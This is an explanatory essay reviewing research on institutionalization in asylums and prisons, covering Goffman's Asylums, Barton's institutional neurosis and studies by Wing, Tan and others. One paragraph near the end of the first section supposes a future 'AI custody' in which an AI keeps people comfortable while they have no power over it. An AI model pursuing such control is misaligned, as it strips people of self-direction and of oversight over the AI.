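# Total institutions and institutionalization in asylums and prisons: which harms come from lost self-direction

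## What institutionalization is and why the loss of choice is hard to isolate

Institutionalization is psychiatrists' and sociologists' term for a set of changes in people who spend years in an asylum, a prison or a similar place. They become passive, depend on the daily routine and show little initiative. Often they also stop wanting to leave. Someone who was at first desperate to get out may turn down the chance ten or twenty years later, and may cope badly outside.

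*Understanding psychiatric institutionalization* (Chow and Priebe, 2013), a review of how psychiatrists have used the term since 1961, describes the case of Samuel, who spent 36 years in a large mental hospital in Northern Ireland. He was held against his will for the first 25 years, then refused discharge because he was happy with his life as it was. In his last ten years he treated the hospital as a lodging house, went to church regularly, and did odd jobs such as gardening for fellow churchgoers. *The Psychological Impact of Incarceration* (Haney, 2001) describes something similar in prisoners, who may come to depend on a structure they once resisted and, in extreme cases, become very uncomfortable when their freedom returns. Craig Haney, a psychologist, thought such extremes rare and the psychological effects of prison often reversible.

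Surveys of patients give similar evidence. The British psychiatrist John Wing rated the symptoms, ward behaviour and attitudes to discharge of men with schizophrenia in two London hospitals, all under sixty and resident for at least two years. Wing (1962) found that the longer-stay men were more often against leaving, even after he allowed for age and type of symptom. Length of stay had no significant association with symptoms, or with ward behaviour apart from one item. Wing (1970), in *The nature of institutionalism in mental hospitals*, repeated the result and placed this slow acquiescence "at the very heart of institutionalism". *Attitudes of longstay psychiatric patients with regard to discharge*, a Dutch survey of 276 long-stay patients in five hospitals, found more mixed attitudes, with 38 per cent in favour of discharge, 36 per cent ambivalent and 26 per cent against. Those who had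 stayed ten years or more were the most attached to the hospital, whatever their age, sex or diagnosis.

Comparisons of this sort are between long-stay patients and those who have stayed a shorter time, but most of the patients who wanted to leave, and could, had already left. Some of the long-stay patients' reluctance to leave may therefore be due to this selection rather than to the length of their stay.

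### Total institutions and two kinds of choice

The sociologist Erving Goffman, who did fieldwork in a Washington mental hospital in the 1950s, supplied the usual name for these places, "total institutions". *Institutionalization* (Johnson and Rhodes, 2007) takes from him the definition of a total institution as a place where many people in a similar situation live and work under one formal administration, cut off from the wider society for an appreciable time. His examples included mental hospitals, jails, barracks, boarding schools, monasteries and ships. The range of examples is useful because monks lose many everyday choices, yet people don't think of them as broken.

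Chow and Priebe reviewed 61 papers and found "institutionalization" used for the buildings, the laws that keep people in them, the paternalism of staff, and the way patients adapt. Only the last of these is a change in a person, and it is the sense that matters here. Some authors call the result "institutionalism". Its signs, according to Johnson and Rhodes, include apathy, submissiveness, dependence on the institution's structure, adoption of its norms, social withdrawal and low self-worth.

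"Loss of choice" also covers two different losses. Routine choice is a say in everyday matters such as when to eat, sleep or wash, and whom to see. Haney observed that prisoners often have no choice over when they get up, what they eat or who shares their cell. Self-direction is deciding one's own aims and the general course of one's life, including where to live. In 1955 the psychiatrist Martin argued that a hospital's efficient organization relieves patients of the need to plan for themselves "in any but the most unimportant trifles". Such patients may keep some routine choice after losing their self-direction. Martin had noticed nurses writing "well institutionalized" in the case notes as praise for patients who had stopped questioning whether they belonged there.

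### How the asylums filled and emptied

The reformers who built the nineteenth-century asylums meant them as sanctuaries in the countryside, away from the temptations of the city. The asylums grew, and most came to provide little more than custody. In *The most important things I have learnt in my career*, Leff (2017) recalls that Friern, on the edge of London, opened in 1851 with 1,000 beds and held 2,500 patients in the 1940s. At the end of 1955 the mental hospitals of England and Wales had 150,804 patients, 73.1 per cent of whom were "certified", meaning they could be legally detained (Hansard, 1956). The number in England alone fell from about 143,500 in 1954 to 78,200 in 1978. The minister who gave those figures attributed the decline mainly to doctors' growing wish to return patients quickly to their normal surroundings, helped by better treatments (Hansard, 1980). In the United States,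 state hospitals held more than 550,000 people at their peak in the 1950s, and NRI's *Use of State Psychiatric Hospitals, 2025* (2025) counted 36,542. The decline may be over, since NRI also found that in 2025, for the first time since the 1950s, more states were adding beds.

Prison populations, by contrast, grew. Johnson and Rhodes report that American prisons and jails held more than 2.3 million people by the end of 2005.

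### Conditions that arrive together

It is hard to tell how much of institutionalization comes from losing routine choice and self-direction, because total institutions also expose residents to other hardships. Asylum patients commonly had little or nothing to do. They lost touch with family and friends, and often lived far from any town. On admission they lost their belongings and ordinary social roles, and were given a label that was hard to shed. The food, rooms and medical care could be wretched. In prisons and on some wards, other residents were dangerous.

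Several of these conditions can produce the same sign. Haney describes prisoners who withdraw socially to stay safe, by being as inconspicuous as they can, though their behaviour looks like that of someone who has given up making decisions. In a maximum-security prison in Tennessee, he reports, more than 40 per cent of the men avoided certain high-risk areas and more than a quarter kept a weapon to hand. Bettelheim and Sylvester, writing in 1948 about children in institutions, blamed emotional impoverishment on a lack of lasting personal relationships. Barton, who coined the term "institutional neurosis" for the condition in mental patients, named seven factors, only some of which concern choice.

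An early experiment shows how hard it is to separate the effects of different institutional conditions. In the 1930s Myerson spent two years at Boston State Hospital moving patients closer to normal living, with more time outdoors, exercise, water treatments, entertainment and better food. Deaths fell and discharges rose. Conditions evidently mattered, but he had changed several at once, and none of the changes Johnson and Rhodes mention gave patients more say over their lives.

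Illness and offending also make the effect of lost choice hard to isolate, because people do not enter asylums or prisons at random. Suppose a man of 24 with schizophrenia enters hospital in 1935. Twenty years later he sits in the same chair for most of the day, says little, and shrugs when a doctor mentions discharge. He may have lost the habit of deciding, because staff have decided when he gets up, what he eats and where he lives for two decades. But in that time he has also had no work, his parents have died and his sister has stopped writing. Schizophrenia by itself often brings apathy and flat emotion. The livelier men who came in with him, and those with a home to go to, have left, so he is still on the ward partly because he was always likely to become this passive.

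Suppose the staff now let him choose a job in the hospital garden, and his mood improves. He has gained a choice, but also an occupation, daylight and the company of other gardeners, so we can't tell from his improvement which of these helped. A researcher would need to compare two similar men doing the same gardening, one who chose it and one whom the staff assigned to it, to tell whether the choice helped. Ruling out the illness as an explanation would require a comparison with men who had been ill for just as long but had lived at home.

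Johnstone, Owens and colleagues made the second kind of comparison in a 1981 study cited by Chow and Priebe. They found no difference in cognitive deficits between in-patients and out-patients with schizophrenia after allowing for age and length of illness. This is good evidence that the hospital did not cause those deficits, but it has little bearing on the wish to stay in hospital, which is a different sign and may have a different cause.

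### Wirt's four explanations

In 1999 Wirt sorted the accounts of institutionalization into four, which Johnson and Rhodes set out together with the evidence for each.

According to the predisposition model, institutional life brings out the syndrome in people who are already prone to it. Wing and Brown, who examined 273 patients, thought people with schizophrenia were especially susceptible because they are vulnerable to understimulation. Liberakis, in a study of 324 patients, found that institutionalization was associated with low intelligence, poor education and disability. According to Chow and Priebe, it also occurs among patients in boarding homes, so it is not confined to asylums.

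The total institution model attributes the syndrome to the institution itself. Wirt held that a restrictive setting with oppressive staff could produce it in almost anyone. The measurements supporting the model come mainly from Wing and Brown, who found that length of stay and the hours a patient spent doing nothing were both major predictors of the syndrome. But hours spent doing nothing measure idleness, so this evidence can count heavily against the institution without showing whether the loss of choice caused any of the harm.

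On the asylum model (Wirt meant "asylum" in the old sense of refuge), wanting to stay is a reasonable judgement about what the hospital offers and the outside world does not, and need not mean that anything has gone wrong with the patient. Weinstein's 1979 review of 38 studies of patients' attitudes to mental hospitals found that favourable views predominated in 79 per cent of them. *Asylums revisited*, which reports a return to Goffman's hospital some twenty years after him, found institutionalization still there but doubted that it always deserved condemnation, and suggested that it might be the best approach for some patients. *Mental patients' attitudes toward hospitalization* found that clinicians' assessments of where 187 patients in an aftercare programme preferred to live strongly predicted who would be back in hospital within a year.

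It is much harder to tell whether the preference is a free judgement or a product of the stay. Drake and Wallach found that patients who preferred the hospital had more past stays, more psychotic symptoms and more severe drug abuse, which fits either explanation. The options outside also matter. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, a 2025 study of people with learning disabilities and autistic people in English hospitals, followed up 21 residents after a year and found 15 still on the same ward. One social worker had applied to 15 or 16 places for a single person, and all had refused. A long stay may have nothing to do with the resident's wishes, and after that many refusals a resident might reasonably stop hoping to leave.

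The evidence from Friern is the hardest to reconcile with the refuge explanation. Leff writes that the main gate was always open and very few patients went out into the street. When closure approached, a third of the patients his team asked wanted to leave, a third wanted to stay and a third were unsure. Yet a year after the move to sheltered homes, 84 per cent of those resettled wanted to remain there. So for many, attachment to the hospital had not been a settled judgement about life outside. People may also tend to prefer wherever they live, in which case the 84 per cent is weaker support for the new homes than it seems.

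In Wirt's last explanation, the symptoms model, institutionalization is the illness itself or the effect of years of treatment in any setting. Mathai and Gopinath studied 80 patients with chronic schizophrenia and 16 with manic-depressive psychosis, and concluded that hospital care had no significant influence on the deficits. Davidson and colleagues likewise found that diagnosis predicted apathy and withdrawal better than where a patient lived. The symptoms model explains apathy well but not reluctance to leave, which was more common among longer-stay patients in Wing's London samples although their symptoms were no worse. The signs called institutionalization therefore probably have more than one cause, and evidence about apathy should not be used to draw conclusions about reluctance to leave, or vice versa.

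Johnson and Rhodes reject the symptoms model, since it denies that there is anything to explain, and set the refuge model aside as a separate phenomenon. They join the other two and add the resident's own perceptions, above all the perception of having lost control. Their proposal can be written as

institutionalization = vulnerability × conditions × perceptions × time,

with the features inside each factor adding up and the factors multiplying one another. They offered this as a hypothesis for others to test, so the multiplication sign should not be taken too literally. It does fit one contrast that they draw. Patients with schizophrenia locked for years in the back wards of state hospitals commonly developed the syndrome, while fit young soldiers in prisoner-of-war camps, who had lost about as much choice as anyone can, usually did not, though they might suffer in other ways.

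If something like this is right, lost choice does not account for a fixed share of the harm. The same loss could severely harm one person and barely affect another, depending on who they are, what other conditions they live in and how long it lasts. This makes findings from asylums hard to apply to AI custody, a hypothetical future in which an AI keeps people safe and comfortable while they have no power over it. No asylum or prison has ever imposed the loss of self-direction by itself, but AI custody would, possibly for life, because danger and squalor would be gone and the people would not be a selection of the ill or the convicted.

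## Goffman's fieldwork in a mental hospital

The hardships of institutional life arrive together, so a close description of each is useful. The best known is Erving Goffman's. He spent a year in 1955–56 at St Elizabeths, a federal psychiatric hospital in Washington with more than 7,000 patients, and based *Asylums* (1961) on this fieldwork. In *Erving Goffman's Asylums and Institutional Culture in the Mid-twentieth-century United States*, Gambino (2013) searched the hospital's archives and found that, before Goffman proposed his project, its doctors had been looking for a social scientist to study efficiency and the results of treatment. Goffman insisted from the start on the freedom to report his findings without censorship.

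Preserved Stories' *In Asylums (1961) Goffman analyzes the inner workings of total institutions* quotes the preface, in which Goffman describes his fieldwork. He began under a thin cover as an assistant to the athletic director and, when pressed, called himself a student of recreation and community life. He spent his days with the patients, avoided socializing with the staff, carried no key and did not sleep on the wards. The top managers knew that he was there to learn about the patient's social world "as this world is subjectively experienced by him".

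Goffman recorded what patients and attendants did, where they went and how they dealt with one another. He collected no counts or symptom ratings and had no comparison group, and a single year was too short to observe the effects of twenty years in the hospital. He said that he was taking the patients' side, since nearly all earlier professional writing took the psychiatrists', and that he had arrived with no great respect for psychiatry.

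*Extracts from Erving Goffman*, a selection for students from his books, includes his outline of the four essays in *Asylums*. The first describes total institutions in general, with mental hospitals and prisons as the main examples. The second follows the "moral career" of the mental patient, meaning the usual sequence of changes in how a person sees himself and others. The third describes how patients keep some distance from what the hospital expects of them. In the fourth, Goffman turns to the staff, compares psychiatry with other expert services that people buy for a fee, and considers how the medical view shapes what staff tell patients about their situation.

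### One place, one schedule, one plan

In ordinary life people tend to sleep, work and play in different places, with different companions and under different authorities. Goffman considered the breakdown of these divisions the central feature of a total institution, and he described four aspects of it. All of life goes on in one place under one authority. Inmates spend each part of the day with a large group of others, whom the staff treat alike and require to do the same thing together. Officials impose a tight schedule in which one activity leads into the next at a fixed time. All the activities are part of a single plan that is supposed to serve the institution's official aims.

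As Goffman noted, a farming family may also spend all its time in one place, but nobody moves its members through the day as a group. Of these features, the schedule and the plan concern choice most directly. The schedule takes away routine choices, such as when to eat or go to bed. The plan goes further because it makes the inmate's whole day serve a purpose that someone else has set.

Staff also didn't tell inmates about decisions on their future. Goffman's example is tuberculosis patients whose doctors conceal the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the likely length of stay. Without this information, patients might be unable to plan for the months ahead, even in comfortable conditions.

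### The mortification of the self

Goffman used an old monastic word, "mortification", for what happens to newcomers. He thought a person's idea of himself depends on arrangements such as his work, his clothes, his home and the way people address him, and that these make up the self more than they support it. If he was right, an institution that removes them damages the person even when nobody means any harm. He set out the steps of mortification in the first essay of *Asylums*. Bernstein and Goffman's *Asylum(s)* reprints long passages of that essay beside a poem that Charles Bernstein made in 1975 by cutting up Goffman's book.

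The first loss comes from the barrier between the inmate and the outside world. A man who was a clerk by day and a father in the evening becomes an inmate round the clock, possibly for years. He can't recover some of what he loses, including the years in which he would have studied, courted or brought up children. Prisoners may also lose the right to vote, write cheques or contest a divorce, sometimes permanently. This loss affects self-direction more than any other, because it removes most of what a person would direct his life towards.

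On admission, staff take the newcomer's life history, photograph, weigh and fingerprint him, give him a number, search him, list his belongings, undress and bathe him, cut his hair and issue him with clothes. They treat him as a human body like any other and ignore what made him a particular person. He may lose his name. He also loses what Goffman called his "identity kit", the combs, razors and cosmetics with which people manage how they look, and gets standard replacements that the institution may recall at intervals. Staff may also test his will. Preserved Stories reproduces Goffman's example from the Irish writer Brendan Behan, whom a warder at Walton prison slapped repeatedly until he addressed a second warder with the deference they wanted. Admission takes away some routine choices, such as what to wear, but its force comes mostly from humiliation, as does that of later indignities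 such as making patients eat every meal with a spoon.

Exposure is a separate injury, in which an inmate can't control who watches him or who knows about his past. A warder sits at the table when a prisoner's wife visits and hears everything they say. On one mental ward, other patients watched electric shock treatment and some helped to hold the patient down. Exposure also contributes to what Goffman called "looping", in which staff treat a person's defence against an insult as a further fault. Someone outside can at least sulk when he has to obey a demeaning order, but an inmate who sulks may be punished again. A patient may present himself calmly at a case conference, and the staff may then produce a bitter letter he wrote to a brother or sister, who forwarded it to the hospital.

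Inmates lost routine choice most plainly in small acts. Adults outside can put off dinner for a few minutes to finish a job, or leave a job early to eat with a friend, and Goffman called this a "personal economy of action". In a jail for young offenders, boys put on their shirts at the command "One!" and their trousers at "Two!". In many institutions inmates had to ask before they could smoke, shave, use the toilet, telephone, spend money or post a letter. A former mental patient described begging nurses for clean linen or a light for her cigarette, and said they would promise it in a minute and walk off. Any staff member could discipline any inmate, so inmates, especially new arrivals, constantly feared breaking a rule.

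A patient who has to ask for a match loses a choice and is also humiliated, whereas a ward rule that lights go out at ten only takes away a choice. Goffman thought the two harms were closely connected, because acts like lighting one's own cigarette show that a person is an adult with some command over his world. Inmates who could no longer perform them might feel that they had been sent back to childhood. On this account, losing choices is harmful partly because it signals low status, so kind and prompt staff could remove part of the harm while still making every decision. Goffman's observations can't show how large that part would be, since the staff he described rarely took away choices without also humiliating patients.

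*The Politics of Presentation* (Becker, 2007) draws attention to Goffman's comparison of the reasons institutions give for these assaults on the self. Religious houses say the assaults are good for people, and armies say they need them for readiness or security. Goffman thought these reasons disguised the practical problem of managing many people in a small space at little expense. If so, much of the humiliation was a by-product of cheap administration and could disappear with more funding, whether or not the inmates gained any power.

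### Privileges and the hidden life of the wards

Staff give back a little of what they have taken away in return for good behaviour. Goffman cited a study of a state mental hospital where an attendant could reward a patient with a better job or bed, coffee on the ward, more privacy or walks without supervision. The attendant could also withdraw all of these, mock the patient, lock him up alone, assign him to clean up after incontinent patients or put him on the list for electric shock. British prisons had four formal stages, each with more pay, company and recreation than the last.

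Goffman pointed out that these privileges were only the absence of deprivations that people outside don't expect to suffer. Adults normally decide how to take their coffee and when to talk without thinking about it. Inmates become absorbed in winning back such choices, and he considered the world they build around these minor privileges perhaps the most important feature of their culture. A patient at the top of the system might thus have many routine choices, and so something to lose by leaving, but the choices depended on his obedience and he still had no say in whether he lived there.

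Inmates respond in several ways. Some withdraw and attend only to what is happening immediately around their bodies. Psychiatrists called this regression, and Goffman thought it often "effectively irreversible". Others openly refuse to cooperate, which can keep morale high but is usually temporary. Converts accept the staff's view of them and try to be perfect inmates. Some long-stay patients copied the attendants' dress and manner and were harsher than the attendants. "Colonized" inmates settle in and build as free a life as they can from what the place provides. Most people do none of these consistently. They "play it cool", go along with staff and fellow inmates as required, and try to get out undamaged.

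Jones and Fowles (1984), in *Total institutions*, describe the colonized inmate as paying lip service to the system, like the subject of a colony waiting for independence. That description is closer to what Goffman called playing it cool. Inmates who played it cool were careful to keep enough ties with the outside to avoid becoming colonized, while colonized inmates had evidently made a life inside. Samuel, who treated his Northern Irish hospital as a lodging house, is a good example of colonization.

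Withdrawal and colonization show different signs of institutionalization. Withdrawal looks like apathy and colonization looks like reluctance to leave, but a colonized inmate may be busy and resourceful. Goffman had thus observed the same separation between apathy and attachment that Wing's London ratings suggested.

The third essay is about patients' resourcefulness. Goffman defined "secondary adjustments" as habitual ways of using unauthorized means, or getting unauthorized ends, that let people avoid the organization's idea of what they should do and be. Gambino's examples from the book range from banging a cup on the table to running a small trade in sweets and cigarettes. Together these practices formed the hospital's "underlife", comparable to a city's underworld. Patients also had "free places", where staff authority was weaker than usual, and some went there only to get away from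 the staff and the noise of the wards. Goffman noticed an air of relaxation and self-determination there that the wards lacked.

Goffman thought these secondary adjustments gave inmates evidence that they still had some control over their surroundings. They also suggest that many patients kept their initiative and used it to get round the rules. A researcher who recorded only behaviour on the ward might have thought these patients were passive. *Asylums revisited*, a later study of the same hospital, also found secondary adjustments, but questioned whether they necessarily follow from institutionalization.

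### Disculturation and the fear of release

Goffman thought that a long stay might cause "disculturation", an untraining that left a person unable to manage some features of daily life outside, rather than replace the inmate's culture with the institution's own. He thought this probably happened because inmates had no opportunity to do certain things and fell behind as the world changed. For example, someone who has not handled money for fifteen years is out of practice, and prices and buses have changed too. Goffman expected the incapacity to be temporary. Jones and Fowles omit this qualification in their summary, writing that the process may leave a person incapable of normal living on return.

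The second essay covers the patient before admission and in hospital, but not after discharge, apart from a footnote that roughly a third of former patients went back. Goffman's "temporarily" was therefore an informed guess. It also applied only to skills. He made no such prediction for the withdrawn patient, whose condition he thought was often permanent.

Goffman also reported that inmates close to release often became anxious and asked one another whether they could "make it on the outside". Some broke a rule on purpose to postpone release without having to admit that they didn't want to go. Goffman thought this anxiety came more from disculturation, and from the stigma that former patients met when they applied for a job or a room, than from an inability to face responsibility after years without any. He gave that last explanation little weight because of what he had seen in mental hospitals.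 Release also often came just when an inmate had learned how the place worked and won his privileges, so that he moved "from the top of a small world to the bottom of a large one".

This part of Goffman's account bears most directly on lost self-direction, and it counts against giving that loss the main role. Among his explanations, only disculturation has much to do with losing the habit of making decisions, and even that is largely a matter of practical skill. His judgement is open to doubt, however. He had no way of measuring how willing patients were to take responsibility, and a patient who had lost the will to run his own life might well have blamed employers and landlords, who were in fact unwelcoming.

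He was more confident about another harm, the feeling that time inside was time taken out of one's life. He argued that this feeling came from being cut off from other people and from gaining nothing to take away at the end, such as savings, a marriage or a qualification, and that harsh conditions alone could not explain it. Better food and gentler staff would therefore do little to relieve it.

### How far the account holds

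*From Total Institution to Status Bloodbath* (Archibald, Kelly and Adorjan, 2015), which on the whole defends Goffman, reports the complaint of the sociologists John Lofland and Greg Smith that he never published a full account of the hospital. He mixed scattered observations from it with those of other researchers, ordinary people and novelists, and gave no rule for choosing among them. The objection is especially serious for mortification, because many of its most striking illustrations come from elsewhere, including a nun made to drink soup from other people's bowls, a flogging in Herman Melville's account of the American navy, and T. E. Lawrence's training depot in the Royal Air Force. They show that such things happened somewhere, but not how often they happened at St Elizabeths.

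Archibald and colleagues reply that Goffman had good reasons to rely on observation. People behave differently when they know a researcher is interested in them, and they tend to describe themselves flatteringly. He also stated many of his assumptions openly so that others could test them. But Archibald and colleagues concede that he probably gave the participants' own experience much less weight than he should have.

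Gambino also notes that although Goffman set out to describe the patient's subjective world, his book contains no sign that he interviewed patients at any length. Patients at St Elizabeths were writing about that world themselves in two newspapers that they largely ran, and they disagreed with one another. After *The Snake Pit*, a film about a grim mental hospital, came out in 1948, one woman wrote that she "felt right at home" watching it, while another insisted that nobody on her ward suffered such treatment. One contributor wrote of a place where people "pray for the dead / and bury the living". Contributors also complained about losing the vote and about the rule against seeing their own medical records.

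Gambino's most important evidence concerns self-government. When staff in the hospital's forensic division began weekly ward meetings in the 1940s, the patients elected officers and adopted parliamentary procedure. In February 1956 an administrator counted a dozen patient-government groups across the hospital. Within a year of Goffman's departure the patients had formed a federation representing every ward, and by 1958 many took their requests for privileges to a board of fellow patients, which made recommendations to the doctors. This was a real change in the system Goffman described, in which an attendant could give and withdraw privileges. Staff also ran group therapy in which patients advised one another, and a 1958 survey found 28 groups of various kinds.

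Goffman knew of these developments and saw nearly all of them as another form of control. He argued that patients got the right to complain, and in exchange the staff expected them to become less loyal to the patients' own rules and more open to the staff's idea of how they should be. Gambino thinks this undervalues what the participants felt, and cites a nurse who saw more confidence, responsibility and self-respect on a ward after its patients set up a council. Her observation is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because no one compared the ward with a similar one that had no council. Goffman and Gambino may both be right, since a patients' board that advises doctors gives patients more routine choice and dignity but leaves the decisions to the doctors.

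Gambino acknowledges that the reforms reached wards for the acutely ill more than wards for people who had spent months or years in the hospital without improving. Patients who edited newspapers were also unlikely to be those whose experience most resembled Goffman's description. St Elizabeths had for years spent more per patient than almost any other hospital in the country. His evidence therefore corrects Goffman more for short-stay patients, who were the majority, than for the long-stay patients in whom institutionalization develops.

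Surveys also challenged Goffman's account. He had described a "betrayal funnel", in which relatives and professionals lead a person step by step from ordinary freedom to the ward. According to Mechanic (1989), in *Remembering Erving Goffman*, the sociologist Linn asked 185 patients about this, most of them within 48 hours of admission, and 75 per cent denied that friends or family had betrayed them. Linn suspected that observers pay too much attention to the most articulate and interesting patients. Weinstein reviewed attitude studies in 1979 and found mostly favourable views of hospitals, then argued in 1994 that Goffman's hostility to psychiatry had led him to ignore such findings. Mechanic agrees that surveys consistently failed to reproduce Goffman's picture, and adds that some poorer patients found the hospital less coercive than their usual lives.

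Two days after admission is a good time to ask patients about betrayal, but much too early to ask about effects that take years to develop. Patients may also give guarded answers when the people who decide on discharge are nearby, though Linn did not think this could explain so large a gap. Mechanic thinks the two methods may measure different things, and he compares them with methods used in research on dieting. None of the 16 studies that gave people standard tests before and after a diet found emotional harm, while all eight that relied on clinical observation during the diet did.

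Patients' high approval of the hospital is strong evidence against the claim that they felt degraded, but hardly any against the claim that long residence changed them, because the stay itself may have made them content.

Mechanic distrusts brief observation because students he sent to a state hospital often came back sure that many patients were not ill, then changed their minds after seeing the same people on worse days. Conditions improved greatly over two decades, but each new group still reported how repressive the hospital was because they had not seen it earlier. After living through the mental illness of someone close to him, Goffman reportedly said that he would have written a very different book by then. Shalin (2010), in *Erving Goffman as a Pioneer in Self-Ethnography?*, connects shifts in Goffman's theory with changes in his life, and Gambino finds more sympathy in one of his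 later essays for families affected by mental illness.

Goffman treated barriers such as locked doors and high walls as the defining symbol of total institutions. Chow and Priebe cite three British studies, published between 2000 and 2009, as evidence that community care has made psychiatric wards less isolated from the outside world. However, a 2002 study found that 22 of 87 acute wards in London were still permanently locked.

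Goffman's defenders answer many of these criticisms by explaining what kind of concept a total institution is. Jones and Fowles call it an "ideal type" in the sociologist Max Weber's sense, a deliberately simplified model for comparison with real places, none of which will fit it exactly. Goffman likewise said that no feature on his list was peculiar to total institutions or common to all of them, and that they were distinguished by having many of the features to an intense degree. Becker adds that by classing convents and officer schools with prisons, and describing them all in the same neutral words, Goffman avoided adopting the judgements of the people who ran them.

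A survey of one hospital can't refute a model of this kind, but the model can't show what harmed that hospital's patients either, because its features occur together. It can help separate causes through comparison of the unlike cases that Goffman grouped together. New cadets at a military academy could not leave the base for two months, receive money from home or discuss their families' wealth. This was much the same stripping that mental patients went through, yet graduates of such schools remembered them with pride and held reunions, while former patients hid their past. Goffman attributed the difference to the standing that each place gave those who left it. The cadets had also mostly chosen to enter and knew roughly when they would leave. Unlike the patients, they had given up nearly all routine choice to pursue an aim of their own.

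## Apathy in long-stay patients: Barton's syndrome and the tests of its cause

Goffman thought that patients who had withdrawn into themselves rarely recovered. The psychiatrists who ran British mental hospitals in the 1950s knew many such patients, and some believed they could help them. One of these psychiatrists, Russell Barton, published a short book in 1959 that called the condition "institutional neurosis". He preferred this term to "institutionalization" because it named a disease rather than a process. In the second edition of *Institutional Neurosis*, Barton (1966) wanted the public to deal with the condition like any other disease, so he described its causes and then its treatment.

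The main signs were apathy, lack of initiative and submissiveness. Tan (1979), a Malaysian study that borrowed Barton's title, *Institutional Neurosis*, lists the other signs from the 1976 edition of Barton's book. Patients lost interest in things, above all in the future, stopped looking after their appearance and toilet, lost their individuality, and accepted with resignation that life would go on unchanged for ever. Some patients also had a stooped posture and shuffling walk that a doctor could recognize across a ward.

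Jha (1972), in *Institutional neurosis*, explained that "neurosis" meant only that the patient could still tell reality from fantasy, as a psychotic patient could not, and implied no theory of hidden conflicts. "Institutional" referred to the place where doctors had first generally recognized the condition. Many people in institutions never develop it, and Jha conjectured that hermits, some housewives and old-age pensioners living alone probably had similar symptoms. Hermits direct their own days, so if they become apathetic in the same way as patients on a back ward, then isolation and an empty day can produce the syndrome in people who have kept all their choices.

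### Martin's argument and Barton's seven factors

Four years before Barton's book, Martin argued that patients deteriorate because the hospital runs their lives for them. In Johnson and Rhodes's account of his argument, the first step is that the patient loses any incentive to take responsibility for his food, clothing and housing, because the hospital provides them. The hospital's organization then relieves him of planning as well. He also learns not to criticize the staff or use his initiative, for fear of the isolation unit. The nurses had not been trained to build relationships with patients, so they relied on the institution's authority to keep order. When a patient became agitated, sending him to isolation was easier than finding out whether the ward, or a quarrel with a nurse, had upset him. Doctors had too many patients and did not share their power with the junior staff who knew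 the patients best.

A kinder hospital could remove one harm, fear of the isolation unit, but provision and organization have their effect even without unkindness. An efficient hospital would relieve patients of planning more completely than a chaotic one. Martin warned against mistaking the resulting quiet for the "true cooperation" that treatment requires. He doubted that the authoritarian system would change and hoped only that psychiatrists would become more aware of it.

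Later writers described the same decline but stressed different causes. Ellenberger, in 1960, compared patients with wild animals in zoos, which have food and shelter but suffer from what he called the "trauma of captivity". A year later, Sommer and Witney stressed the patient's move from the admission ward to the "continued treatment" ward, which had fewer staff and poorer surroundings. In their account, the patient took the move as a rejection, saw himself as a failure and lost hope. In 1967 Gruenberg described a "social breakdown syndrome", a set of behaviours that he thought appeared more or less independently of the patient's underlying disorder. He divided the decline into seven steps, and admission to hospital was only the fourth, so on his account the decline begins before hospital staff make any decisions for the patient. After admission, the patient learns to comply with the rules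 to stay out of trouble, loses touch with family and friends, and finally identifies with the other patients and tries to be a "good patient" who anticipates what the staff want.

Barton's explanation was a list of seven factors, and he matched each with a treatment.

| Factor | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Loss of contact with the outside world | Re-establish the patient's outside contacts |
| Enforced idleness | Useful occupation, recreation and social events, 14 hours a day, seven days a week |
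| Bossiness of medical and nursing staff | Change the staff's attitude |
| Loss of personal friends, possessions and personal events | Let the patient have friends and belongings and enjoy personal events |
| Drugs | Reduce them |
| Ward atmosphere | Make the ward homely, friendly and permissive |
| Loss of prospects outside | Make the patient aware of housing, work and friends outside |

The 1976 edition had an eighth factor, "brutality, browbeating and teasing".

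Of Barton's factors, only bossiness is directly about choice. Barton used "ward atmosphere" mostly to mean smell, noise and drabness, for which he recommended bright colours, carpets, cushions and curtains, although his remedy also asked for a permissive ward. Possessions allow some routine choice, since a woman with two dresses of her own can decide which to wear. Loss of prospects is closer to self-direction, because a man with no home or job to go to has little to plan for. The other factors are deprivations a person could suffer while still making his own decisions.

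Barton's treatment for idleness conflicts somewhat with the rest of his programme. A timetable that fills fourteen hours of every day, however enjoyable, is the kind of tight schedule that Goffman counted among the marks of a total institution. Unless patients helped to choose the activities, it would reduce idleness by taking away what little control they had over their time. If apathetic patients had become more active on a full timetable drawn up entirely by the staff, this would have suggested that idleness was the main cause of their apathy and lost choice a minor one. But Barton wanted hospitals to correct all the factors together, which makes his programme as hard to interpret as Myerson's in Boston.

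### What a clinical description can establish

A doctor who has watched hundreds of patients over many years can establish that certain signs tend to occur together and appear in people with different diagnoses. If some patients recover when the ward changes, he also knows that the condition is not always permanent. He is less able to judge how common it is, because he remembers the striking cases. He can say even less about the cause, since nearly every patient he sees has been idle, bossed about, cut off and short of prospects for years. Barton's factors are in effect a list of what was wrong with the hospitals, and the list could grow from seven to eight because clinical observation let him add factors but gave him little means of ruling any out.

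Tan tried to test the list on a random sample of 50 men and 50 women from the long-stay wards of Hospital Bahagia, a large mental hospital in Malaysia, where they had lived for about nineteen years on average. He rated each patient on seven signs of the syndrome. More than 90 per cent were markedly submissive, had lost their individuality and were resigned to things going on as before, and 63 per cent were markedly apathetic. None had a severe form of the posture and walk, possibly because the hospital took patients out every evening for exercise. Tan classed 59 of the 100 as having the syndrome in severe form.

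Tan then compared the severe cases with the milder ones. The syndrome was more severe in patients who took part in fewer activities and in women with no personal belongings. Both findings fit Barton's view of idleness and possessions, but the activities Tan counted included making one's own bed, bathing without help and washing one's own dishes. Patients who have lost initiative and stopped caring for themselves will by definition do fewer of these things, so the count measures the syndrome as much as its cause. Thirty-one patients did not know their own names, an impairment that ward routine seems unlikely to explain. Severe cases were also more common among patients who had never been to school (51 of 79) than among those who had (8 of 21), although the association was statistically significant only among the men.

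Tan found no association between severity and either length of stay or a history of abuse, which 30 patients reported. He also tried, unsuccessfully, to measure bossiness by asking patients whether there were too many regulations. About half said no and the rest did not respond. Tan suspected that submissiveness itself might explain these answers. Bossiness, the factor closest to lost choice, is therefore especially hard to study by asking patients, because those most affected by it have stopped complaining.

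### Three hospitals, 1960 to 1968

John Wing and the sociologist George Brown ran a much better test. They chose three British mental hospitals with contrasting social conditions and assessed long-stay patients with schizophrenia in each in 1960, and again in 1964 and 1968. They rated symptoms and attitudes to discharge, had nurses rate behaviour on the ward, listed each patient's personal possessions, and asked the head nurse and other staff how patients spent the day.

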